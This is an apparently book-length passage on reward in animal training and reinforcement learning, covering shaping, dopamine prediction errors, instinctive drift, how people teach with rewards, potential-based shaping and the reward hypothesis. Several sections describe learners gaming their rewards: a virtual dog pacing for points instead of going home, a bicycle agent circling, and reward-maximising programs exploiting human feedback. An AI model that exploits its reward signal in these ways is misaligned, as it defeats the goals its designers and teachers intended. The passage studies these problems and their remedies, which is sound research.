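| 1 | Nothing in particular. The trainer clicks and gives a treat at once, until the dog looks for food whenever it hears the click |
| 2 | Lying down |
| 3 | Lying down and turning the head towards one shoulder |
| 4 | Turning further, so that the dog's weight falls on one hip |
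| 5 | Rolling on to one side |
| 6 | Rolling on to the back |
| 7 | Rolling right over |
| 8 | Rolling right over after the trainer says "roll over", and at no other time |

At each stage, the trainer rewards something the dog already does now and then, so the dog never has to search for long. The method works because someone who knows the steps gives feedback on each one, just as a reward after every digit made the lock easy to open. According to Macmillan, Skinner needed only 20 minutes to shape a dog named Agnes to wander in, stand on her hind legs and jump.

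The trainer also avoids the problem of the football-playing agent that kept touching the ball for the bonus. She stops rewarding each approximation once the dog can do the next one, so the dog cannot keep getting rewards for only lying down. In the last stage she adds a command, which is an observation and not a reward. If she teaches a second trick with its own command, the commands serve as a small goal input, and she can choose between the tricks by speaking. This is a modest version of Turing's plan to use rewards to teach a machine to obey orders.

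### Goals and habits

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats need a reward to learn. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), they put hungry rats into a maze with 14 junctions, each with one correct turn and one dead end. Each rat ran once a day while the experimenters counted its errors. One group found food at the end every day, and a second group never did. A third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it every day from the eleventh on.

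Up to the eleventh day, the third group made about as many errors as the group that never found food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, it did about as well as the rats that had found food from the start. Tolman called this latent learning, because what the rats had learned did not show in their behaviour until the food gave them a reason to use it. Picking the right turn at 14 junctions takes 14 bits of information, far more than one meal could supply, so the rats had learned the layout from their observations on the unrewarded runs.

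These runs may not have been entirely unrewarded, since a rat might like being taken out of a maze. Even the rats that never found food made somewhat fewer errors as the days went by. But they left the maze in the same way every day and never improved suddenly, so the food must account for most of the change.

Latent learning does not prove that a rat acts to get the food. Adams and Dickinson tested this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then removed the lever and made the rats ill with lithium chloride after they ate one of the two foods, so some rats became averse to the earned food and others to the free food. When Adams and Dickinson put the lever back, it no longer delivered anything. The rats averse to the earned food pressed it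 less than the others.

This result is informative only because the lever delivered no food during the test. If it had, each unpleasant pellet could have weakened the habit of pressing, as Thorndike's law predicts. The rats' pressing was directed at a goal, because without pellets they could only have known to press less by combining two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

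More training can remove this flexibility. Adams (1982) compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The illness reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, which kept pressing for a food it had learned to avoid. The longer training seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit of the kind Thorndike described. This change is hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reported five failed attempts to make people's behaviour inflexible by overtraining them.

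A program can have habits in the same sense. Suppose an action's outcome becomes less valuable. A program that stores only one number for each action, recording how much reward it has brought, will keep choosing that action until it has received the lower reward. A program that predicts each action's outcome and then looks up the outcome's value can change at once. Both programs have the same narrow goal and may learn the same behaviour from the rewards in training. An observer can tell them apart only by changing the value of an outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did.

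### When instinct gets in the way

Legg and Hutter's fifth premise is that anything may cause the reward, so a tester can set any goal. Thorndike tried something similar with a box that he opened whenever the cat inside licked or scratched itself, acts that have no natural connection with getting out. The cats learned to do this, but their licks shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out, and their scratches to a wave of the paw. If Thorndike did not open the box after one of these feeble movements, the cat did not immediately try again, although it would have with a lever, and he did not know why.

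Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, met a more serious form of this problem in their business training animals for shows and advertising displays. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. It was slow to let go of even one coin. When it had to deliver two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the box, as if washing food.

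The Brelands also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with one reward for every four or five coins. The pigs were quick at first, but over several weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. Making it hungrier did not help. The Brelands called this instinctive drift, in which a learned behaviour gradually gives way to an instinctive one, even when the instinctive one delays the reward or deprives the animal of food.

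A reward-maximising agent would have dropped the coin into the box, so the goal of getting as much reward as possible describes these animals poorly. A common explanation is that the coins came to stand for food, and the animals began to treat them like food, which raccoons wash and pigs root for. If so, the rewards taught the animals to deliver coins but also caused the behaviour that interfered with delivery. The fifth premise still holds as a claim about an ideal agent. With real animals, a trainer can reward almost any action with food, but she cannot count on the action lasting.

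### Failing a task and not knowing what it is

A researcher testing a person's memory can first explain what to remember. Legg and Hutter point out that an animal has to discover this from the rewards, so its score depends both on how well it can solve the task and on how well it has learned what the task is. They say the results therefore need careful interpretation, and cite a 1997 paper on the role of "instructions" in animal memory tests by Thomas Zentall, a psychologist at the University of Kentucky.

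Zentall's main example is an experiment on how well pigeons remember time. A light comes on for either 2 or 10 seconds, and the pigeon then chooses between a red and a green key. Red earns food after the short light and green after the long one. Once the pigeon has learned this, the experimenter adds a delay of a few seconds between the light and the choice. The pigeon still does well after short lights, but after long lights its accuracy falls quickly, and with a long enough delay it picks red most of the time. Researchers call this the choose-short effect, and they used to explain it by supposing that a remembered duration shrinks, so that 10 seconds comes to seem like 2.

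But as Zentall (2018) points out in *The Value of Research in Comparative Cognition*, the pigeon has never experienced a delay before, and the delay is usually dark, like the pause between trials. The pigeon may take it to mean that the trial is over. When the two keys light up, they would then seem to the pigeon to belong to a new trial with no light at the start, and no light is more like a short light than a long one. The pigeon would pick red even if it could remember the 10 seconds perfectly.

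In *Timing in Pigeons*, Sherburne, Zentall and Kaiser (1998) tested this by changing the lighting. They trained some pigeons with dark pauses between trials and others with lit pauses, then gave both groups dark and lit delays.

| Pause between trials in training | Dark delay in the test | Lit delay in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Choose-short effect | No choose-short effect |
| Lit | No choose-short effect | Choose-short effect |

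A shrinking memory would not explain why the lighting had to match. *Instructional Ambiguity in the Discrimination of and Memory for the Duration of a Stimulus* (Zentall, 2006) describes a later experiment in which Dorrance, Kaiser and Zentall included delays from the beginning of training, so the pigeons could learn what a delay meant. The results showed that the earlier tests had underestimated the birds' memory. Accuracy hardly fell as the delay increased from 0 to 4 seconds, and other pigeons, trained with longer delays, were still right more than 60% of the time after 16 seconds, compared with 50% for guessing.

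Later evidence suggests that confusion is only part of the explanation. In *Short-term memory for temporal intervals*, Pinto and Machado (2011) made the delay different from the pause between trials and still found the choose-short effect. In *Number-of-responses matching in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Pinto and Mota trained pigeons to choose one key after pecking 5 times and another after pecking 15 times. If a delay makes pigeons think that a new trial has begun, they should choose as they do when they have had nothing to peck. But the birds favoured the key for the smaller number after no pecks and had no preference on average after a delay. Zentall grants that his account cannot explain why longer pauses between trials also make pigeons choose "short" more often.

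The same confound can make animals look cleverer than they are. In one kind of experiment, a pigeon sees a colour and then a cue that shows whether a memory test will follow. A "forget" cue normally means no test, and so no food. When the experimenter gives a test anyway, the pigeon does badly. Researchers took this as a sign that pigeons, like people, can drop a memory on command, but the bird might be frustrated by a cue that means no food, or surprised by the test. When experimenters removed these other causes, the effect usually disappeared.

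Roper, Kaiser and Zentall (1995), in *True directed forgetting in pigeons*, suspected that the improved experiments gave the pigeons no reason to forget. They made the forget cue the start of a second task, so that the pigeon had something more useful to remember than the colour. It earned food by choosing correctly between vertical and horizontal lines, and the correct choice depended on which of two forget cues it had seen. On surprise tests, the six pigeons remembered the colour 73.0% of the time after a forget cue and 86.4% of the time after a remember cue. Before the cues were introduced, the birds had needed an average of 47.2 sessions to learn to match colours after a four-second delay.

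Pigeons may even learn such a cue as a general instruction. Roper, Chaponis and Blaisdell (2006) found that forget cues trained in one task also worked well in another. Other animals do not always transfer what they learn. In *"Bear-ly" Learning*, Vonk and Jett (2018) gave two black bears extended training on a memory task. The bears had some success but did not generalise the rule behind it.

Comparing species is harder still. One suggestion is to measure how much an animal's learning speeds up with practice, rather than how fast it learns a single task. The experimenter rewards an animal for choosing black but not white, then reverses the rule repeatedly and records how much faster the animal learns each time. When the cues are visual, monkeys improve more than rats, and rats more than pigeons. But rats improve more with smells than monkeys do with pictures, so the rat's rank depends on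 which sense the task uses.

For Legg and Hutter, the confound may be partly acceptable, since finding out what brings reward is a useful ability in an unfamiliar environment. But a single score cannot show whether an agent was slow to find the goal or bad at reaching it. Comparing two agents' scores is also unfair if only one has had the rules explained.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The strongest evidence that animal brains work like reinforcement learning programs comes from dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Wolfram Schultz had recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning to expect fruit juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that the cells signal the error that drives temporal-difference learning:

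$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ is the reward the animal expected from its previous state, and $V(s')$ is the reward it expects from its new state. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, $\gamma$ is 1.

| Situation | Prediction error | What the dopamine cells did |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ | Burst of activity at the juice |
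| Light that the monkey has learned to associate with juice | $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ | Burst at the light |
| Expected juice after the light | $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ | No change at the juice |
| No juice after the light | $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ | Dip when the juice should have come |

On this account, a trainer's click works because, like the light, it produces a positive prediction error itself. The dog gets a learning signal immediately, so the treat can come a little later.

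A temporal-difference learner passes credit back one step at a time, as in the lock example, so its prediction error should move gradually from the reward to the cue. For years, experimenters mostly saw the dopamine burst at the reward fade while the one at the cue grew. Amo and colleagues then found the gradual shift in mice (*A Gradual Temporal Shift of Dopamine Responses Mirrors the Progression of Temporal Difference Error in Machine Learning*, 2022).

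In the same year, Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error account of dopamine in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should have shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place, but it grew. Jeong and colleagues proposed that after a meaningful event such as a reward, the brain looks back for events that preceded it more often than chance would predict. Dopamine would then mark which events are worth explaining.

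Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories against each other in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals During Associative Learning*. Mice learned that a smell predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original smell and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different smell came before the extra rewards, neither changed. The backward-looking model predicted the wrong result. The prediction-error account, in the form of temporal-difference learning, predicted the right one if it assumed that mice represent the time between trials in a suitable way.

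Other results limit how much the standard model explains. In that model, each reward shifts the estimate by a set fraction of the error, so more rewards mean more learning. *Duration Between Rewards Controls the Rate of Behavioral and Dopaminergic Learning* (Burke and colleagues, 2026) found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Removing up to 19 of every 20 pairings of cue and reward over a fixed period did not change how much the mice learned overall.

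Some dopamine signals do not depend on reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal*, trained mice to choose a side according to a sound. In one part of the brain, dopamine signalled how far a movement differed from what the mouse usually did in that situation, regardless of reward. This signal strengthened actions the mouse had often repeated. The finding resembles Thorndike's idea that repetition alone can strengthen a connection, and may help explain how habits form.

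### Where animal reward and programmed reward differ

| | Food given to an animal | Reward sent to a program |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The trainer controls the food, but the animal's body and brain determine what it is worth | A rule chosen by the designer, or a person's rating |
| Whether it satiates | Yes, usually within one session | No, unless the designer builds this in |
| Whether it arrives as a number | No, it arrives as tastes, smells and other sensations | Yes |

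*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes rewards, which are innate, from values, which an animal learns. Honey is rewarding because evolution favoured animals that liked rich food, and an animal learns to value whatever leads to honey. Innate rewards can be very specific. Koalas, for example, eat eucalyptus leaves from a branch but refuse the same leaves once they are picked and laid on a flat surface, so a trainer could not use a plate of leaves as a reward. People can also teach each other with praise or a frown, which often work as messages about what to do.

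Satiation limits how much a trainer can teach in a day. Roper, Kaiser and Zentall kept their pigeons at 80% of their normal weight so that food would remain rewarding. Pinto and Mota kept theirs at 85%, gave them only a few seconds' access to grain for each right answer, and ran one session of 64 trials a day, six days a week. The seven birds that learned the task took 20.3 sessions on average, or about 1,300 trials over more than three weeks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by contrast, could train on millions of attempts without its reward losing value.

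A designer can give a program something like an appetite. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*, define the reward from an outcome as the amount by which it brings the body closer to its ideal state:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

where $H_t$ is the body's state at time $t$ and $D$ measures its distance from the ideal. Let $D$ be the square of the number of pellets an animal still needs. The next pellet is worth $25 - 16 = 9$ to an animal that needs five, $1 - 0 = 1$ to one that needs only one more, and $0 - 1 = -1$ to one that is already full. The pellet is the same each time, so a trainer who counts pellets does not know how much reward she is giving.

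A trainer also cannot directly measure how much reward an animal gets from a treat. By offering her dog a choice, she can learn that it prefers liver to biscuit, but not that liver is worth 0.8 and biscuit 0.3. Measuring dopamine would not give her these values, because the dopamine signal reflects the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. There may also be more than one such signal. Masset and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, found that different dopamine cells in mice discount future rewards at different rates. A mouse therefore seems to use many values of the discount factor $\gamma$ at once, whereas Legg and Hutter's return uses only one.

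## Reward as a quantity to collect and reward as a message

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-year-old whose parents give him a sweet when he uses the toilet for the first time. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it is the right thing to do, since his parents would not have given him a sweet otherwise. A reward-maximising learner draws the first conclusion because it treats feedback as a quantity to collect, while an action-signalling learner draws the second because it treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants.

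Legg and Hutter's agents all maximise reward. If the people giving rewards expect a learner to interpret those rewards as messages, such an agent may succeed at maximising reward and still have the wrong goal.

### Two models of a learner

In both models the learner takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the teacher responds with feedback $f_t$ between −1 and 1. The reward-maximising learner values an action by the feedback it brings at once plus the discounted feedback it can lead to:

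$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

In every state, the learner picks the action with the highest value. The model does not specify whether the learner finds these values by trial and error or by planning.

The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each candidate is, given the history $h_t$ of states, actions and feedback:

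$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability the learner gave to $\pi^*$ being the target policy before any feedback. The other factor is the probability that the teacher would send feedback $f_i$ if $\pi^*$ were the policy she wanted. The learner then takes the action that most probably belongs to the target policy.

Suppose a dog at a fork thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to go left or right. It expects her to reward a correct turn nine times out of ten and a wrong turn one time out of ten. It turns left and gets a biscuit, which raises its probability that she wants it to go left from 0.5 to 0.9. A second biscuit for the same turn raises it to 0.988. This dog would learn almost nothing from further biscuits, while a reward-maximising dog would value each biscuit as much as the first if it stayed equally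 hungry.

When the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both learners end up doing the same thing, so an experiment with one lever cannot distinguish them. They can differ once the rewards stop. Ho and colleagues had made this point in *Social is special*, using the example of Allen, a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen wrote them only to collect praise, he should stop after he graduates and his mentor no longer reads his work, but he has no reason to change if he took the praise as information about good writing.

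### The dog that never goes home

The learners can also differ while the rewards continue. Imagine a path with two tiles, A and B, that leads to a house. The owner wants her dog to walk from A to B and then go in. She gives it a reward of 1 for each of these steps and nothing for stepping back from B to A. An action-signalling dog soon goes home, because the rewards mark the right steps. A reward-maximising dog with a discount factor of 0.9 compares the returns:

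| What the dog does, starting at A | Return if stepping back brings 0 | Return if stepping back costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes home | $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ | $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ |
| Paces between A and B for ever | $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots \approx 5.26$ | $1 - 0.9 + 0.9^2 - \dots \approx 0.53$ |

Without the penalty, the dog does best by never going home. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain.

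The owner can break the cycle by changing any one of three rewards and leaving everything else as it was. She could penalize stepping back by more than 0.71, reward the step from A to B with less than 0.21, or reward entering the house with more than 4.74. The cycle also disappears if the dog is short-sighted enough, with a discount factor below about 0.62, because the reward at the house is then worth more to it than stepping back to earn the reward for the path again.

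### Extra rewards that cannot make a loop pay

The standard theorem about these loops arose from a problem with a simulated bicycle, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a program to ride the bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

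The slides explain a 1999 paper with the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell asked which extra rewards $F$ a designer can add to a task's original reward $R$ without changing the best policy. They proved that when $F$ has the potential-based form from the football example, $F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, a policy is optimal for $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal for $R$. They also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is some task in which a policy that is optimal for $R+F$ is not optimal for $R$.

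To see why these rewards are safe, let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Adding $F$ changes this value to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, the best action does not change.

The same cancellation prevents loops from paying. Over $n$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

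because all the potentials in between cancel. Without discounting, a loop ends where it began and the sum is zero, which is the explanation that Parr (2024) gives in *Shaping*. With discounting, the first term shrinks towards nothing as the steps go on, so the extra rewards approach a total of $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever way the agent goes.

In the dog example, the original reward is 1 for entering the house and 0 for everything else. Suppose the potential is −1 at A and 0 at B and in the house. The step from A to B then earns an extra 1, the step into the house earns nothing extra, and stepping back from B to A earns −0.9. This is the owner's first scheme with a penalty added. The penalty cancels the dog's next reward for walking from A to B, which is worth 0.9 because it comes one step later. Going home is now worth 1.9 and pacing 1, compared with 0.9 and 0 under the original reward. Both values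 are 1 higher, so the dog has as much reason to go home as before. The earlier penalty of 0.71 was enough only because entering the house earned 1, but a penalty of 0.9 works however small that reward is.

Parr adds Eric Wiewiora's observation that potential-based rewards have the same effect as starting the agent off with $\Phi$ as its estimate of each state's value. They are in effect a hint about where to find reward. So the extra rewards that a designer can safely give to a reward-maximiser in any task work like information.

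The theorem applies when the original reward stays in place while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this case from systems in which human feedback replaces the original reward, so there may be no original policy to preserve. The dog's owner is in the second situation if her biscuits are the only reward the dog gets.

### What people do when they train a virtual dog

Ho and colleagues used positive reward cycles, which are loops of steps that earn a net positive reward, to find out how people teach. Participants taught a dog to cross a three-by-three grid of tiles from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right. The dog had to walk up the left side and along the top, staying off the other four tiles, which were garden. After each step, the teacher chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1). Someone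 teaching a reward-maximiser would have to avoid creating positive reward cycles, while someone who only wanted to mark steps as right or wrong could ignore them.

| Experiment | Teachers analysed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | Respond to 24 single steps, each by a different dog | 36 of 39 rewarded at least one loop |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 (physical) and 35 of 40 (verbal) rewarded a loop |
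| 2a | 37 | Train one dog for 8 days as it improves | 24 of 37 still rewarded a six-step loop on the last day |
| 2b | 41 | Train one dog for 13 days, 7 of them in a row without mistakes | The loop paid 0.19 on average on day 12, not clearly more than zero |
| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | Train a program that learns from the feedback | Teachers had far more success with action-signalling programs |

The count of 36 in the first experiment does not depend on how the experimenters valued a shock or a treat. For loops through the garden, Ho and colleagues asked the teachers whether a dog would prefer a given mixture of punishments and rewards to getting neither. The teachers mostly followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn rewards by walking back and forth.

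The dogs in the second set of experiments followed a script, although the teachers believed their training was working. The figure of 24 out of 37 comes from *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the first two experiments. Teachers reduced their rewards as the dog improved, and by day 12 of the longer experiment the six-step loop yielded almost no reward overall. But they still gave an average reward of about 0.43 for each correct step before the last. An experienced animal trainer would have stopped rewarding the early steps sooner.

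In the third set, each teacher trained one of six programs for ten days. Four programs maximised reward and two were action-signalling learners, one of which began by treating all 2,592 possible target policies as equally likely. All six learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximisers often walked along it collecting rewards without entering the house. All six had learned the full task from simulated teachers who gave large rewards for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, so the task was not too hard for them. Human teachers did no better when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

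Programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach. In the two dog versions, teachers had less success with programs that planned ahead than with programs that learned by habit. Teachers also did not adapt when a program exploited their rewards. They cut rewards no faster for the reward-maximisers than for the other programs, and sometimes gave the reward-maximisers slightly more.

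Ho and colleagues designed the garden so that a sensible way of marking right and wrong steps would create a loop. The experiments therefore cannot show how often such loops occur in ordinary life. The virtual dogs also had no wishes, whereas a real dog gets tired or full and may want to be indoors.

### A short-sighted learner would also fit

The experiments rule out the idea that teachers imagine the learner as a far-sighted reward-maximiser. They might instead imagine a learner that interprets their feedback, or one that pursues only its next reward. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried a range of discount factors with 749 people. Each person trained three dogs to head for a door from any of four tiles in a row. The dog started beside the door, so the teacher had to drive it away before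 teaching it to come back.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser, $\gamma = 0$ | 47–51% |
| Reward-maximiser, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% |
| Reward-maximiser, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 35–37% |
| Reward-maximiser, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, two versions | 26–33% |

People did best with a learner that ignored the future completely, and worse with the action-signalling learners. Chuang and colleagues show that one of their action-signalling learners is mathematically the same as a reward-maximiser with $\gamma = 0$, except that it averages all the feedback it has received for an action, so the result conflicts less with the earlier study than it first appears to. The most successful learner gave new feedback a weight of 0.9 and so almost forgot the old. Forgetting probably helps in a task where the teacher has to reverse her own earlier lessons. The comparison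 shows that loops alone cannot prove that people think of feedback as a message, though it does not show that they think of it as a quantity.

Research on punishment provides more direct evidence. If a punishment works only as an incentive, a harmless one should have little effect. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicated something. In some situations they preferred the harmless one. They looked for the message in a punishment and expected the offender to learn more when the message was easier to work out. A learner that responds only to incentives would not behave as participants expected. However, the experiments measured what people expect of punishment, not how much anyone learned from it.

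The meaning of a message also depends on who sends it, whereas a reward-maximiser values a reward the same whoever gives it. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which praise could discourage people. Learners who believed that a teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. MIT's *Learning from punishment* reports on research in which people judged punishments in imaginary societies. Their conclusions about the punished act and the authority's fairness depended on their prior beliefs about both.

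### Programs that learn from people

Researchers ran into this problem early when they let people train programs. Ho and colleagues report that programs designed to maximise human rewards often unlearned what they could already do, or picked up unwanted behaviour that their trainers did not notice. Two methods, TAMER and COACH, dealt with the problem by changing how the program uses the feedback.

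Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. The program learns to predict how a person will rate each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up later ratings, so in effect its discount factor is 0. At tile B, our dog would compare predicted ratings of 1 for entering the house and 0 for stepping back, and go in. According to Ho and colleagues, such a short-sighted program cannot usefully generalise what it has learned to future actions.

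James MacGlashan and colleagues, who included Ho and Littman, published COACH in 2017. They had noticed that people's feedback depends on what the learner already does, just as the dog trainers' rewards fell when the dog improved. COACH therefore uses feedback as the advantage (how far an action beat expectations) in a policy-gradient update, which changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

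$$f_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

so praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback changes nothing. Suppose the owner stops praising a dog that now walks to B every time. A TAMER program would gradually learn to predict a rating of 0 for that step. A COACH program would leave the habit alone.

Many newer systems treat human feedback openly as evidence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and describes each as a choice that a person makes from a set of options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same framework. If the person chooses an option $c$ that stands for the behaviour $\xi$, the learner assumes that

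$$P(c \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp(\beta\, r_w(\xi))$$

where $r_w(\xi)$ is the total reward of that behaviour under a candidate reward function $w$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses well. Suppose one attempt at a task is worth 2 and another is worth 1. The person prefers the better attempt 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, and 99% of the time if it is 5. If $\beta$ is 0 she chooses at random, and her choices carry no information. The learner works backwards from her choices to the reward functions that best explain them.

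The learner then usually trains a policy to maximise the reward it has inferred. Developers use the same two stages to train language models on human preferences, first reading people's feedback as a message and then turning it into a quantity for the model to collect. This can avoid the dog's problem, because a person who compares two whole attempts can prefer a dog that goes home to one that paces. But the inferred reward has to be accurate for behaviour that nobody compared. In the 2025 framework, the learner also takes ratings, but not comparisons, at face value by assuming that a behaviour's reward equals the number the person gave.

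Other systems still add feedback directly to the reward. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a program decodes people's reactions from their brain waves and uses those reactions to train a robot, so the person need not be sending a message. The robot learned best when the feedback had a weight of 0.7, the highest of the three weights the researchers compared. In *CueLearner* (2025), a person instead tells a robot how to improve an action, which carries more information than a score and takes less effort than demonstrating the right action.

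### When both sides do their part

Suppose the owner in the two-tile example rewards every correct step, as many of the teachers did, and her dog is a perfect reward-maximiser. Her feedback is accurate, since both steps are correct. But the policy with the highest return is to keep pacing, so the dog never goes home, and more skill at maximising reward would not help. In Legg and Hutter's terms, pacing is the dog's broad goal because it brings the most reward.

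This weakens their fourth premise, that a signal of how good things are has the simplest possible meaning. A reward of 1 can mean "your situation is good", which is how Legg and Hutter define it, or "that was the right step", which is how many of the teachers in the experiments seem to have used it.

One remedy is to change how the teacher gives rewards. She could reward only the final result, which makes the search longer, or work out a penalty for every step backwards. But Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake.

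The other remedy is to change the learner, which also has drawbacks. An action-signalling learner needs a set of policies that the teacher might have in mind and a model of how she gives feedback. This is much less than understanding a language, but more than Legg and Hutter wanted to assume. The learner also aims to reproduce the teacher's policy, so it will copy her detour if she does not know the shortest way home. A reward-maximiser that gets a reward only at the house can find a shorter way by itself.

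Interpreting rewards as messages makes sense only if someone is sending them. The payouts in the Two Coins Game follow a fixed rule, and a player who wants the coins is right to treat them as a quantity to collect. The same is true in a test of machine intelligence where a program computes the rewards from a rule that correctly captures the task. The difficulty arises when a person decides on each reward as she watches, as the dog trainer in Legg and Hutter's comparison does.

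## Which goals can be expressed as a reward

The owner of the reward-maximising dog could get it to go home by changing a single reward. Legg and Hutter's fifth premise, that anything may cause the reward, suggests that for any goal, some choice of rewards will work. Richard Sutton stated a similar idea, his reward hypothesis, in 2004. In his view, we can usefully understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum" of one number the agent receives, its reward.

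The hypothesis has two readings. On the first, a designer can always find rewards that make a reward-maximising agent pursue her goal. On the second, we can always describe an agent with its own purposes as maximising some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls the designer's goals objective and the agent's own goals subjective. Legg and Hutter's premise depends only on the first reading, because in their framework a designer or tester decides what earns reward. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often choose inconsistently, which is a difficulty for the second reading. Its defenders can reply that a person may have a consistent goal but pursue it badly.

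Both readings are trivially true if a goal is just one fixed way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer who knows which action she wants in every state can give a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other. But then she has already solved the task, like someone who rewards each digit of the lock. The same method makes the second reading uninformative. Describing the Brelands' pigs as maximising a reward for tossing coins in the air only restates what they did.

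Researchers therefore usually treat a goal as a ranking of policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy, but it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than staying put. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that an agent in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the rewards also have to rank the imperfect policies it might learn instead.

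### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions under which a ranking has a matching reward. The designer compares histories, which here contain only observations and actions. Since chance may affect what happens, she also compares lotteries over histories. $A \succsim B$ means she likes lottery $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means she likes them equally. The mixture $pA + (1-p)B$ means playing $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

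The first four conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | Promote happiness and justice, when the designer cannot compare a gain in one with a loss in the other |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Do better on at least two of three criteria |
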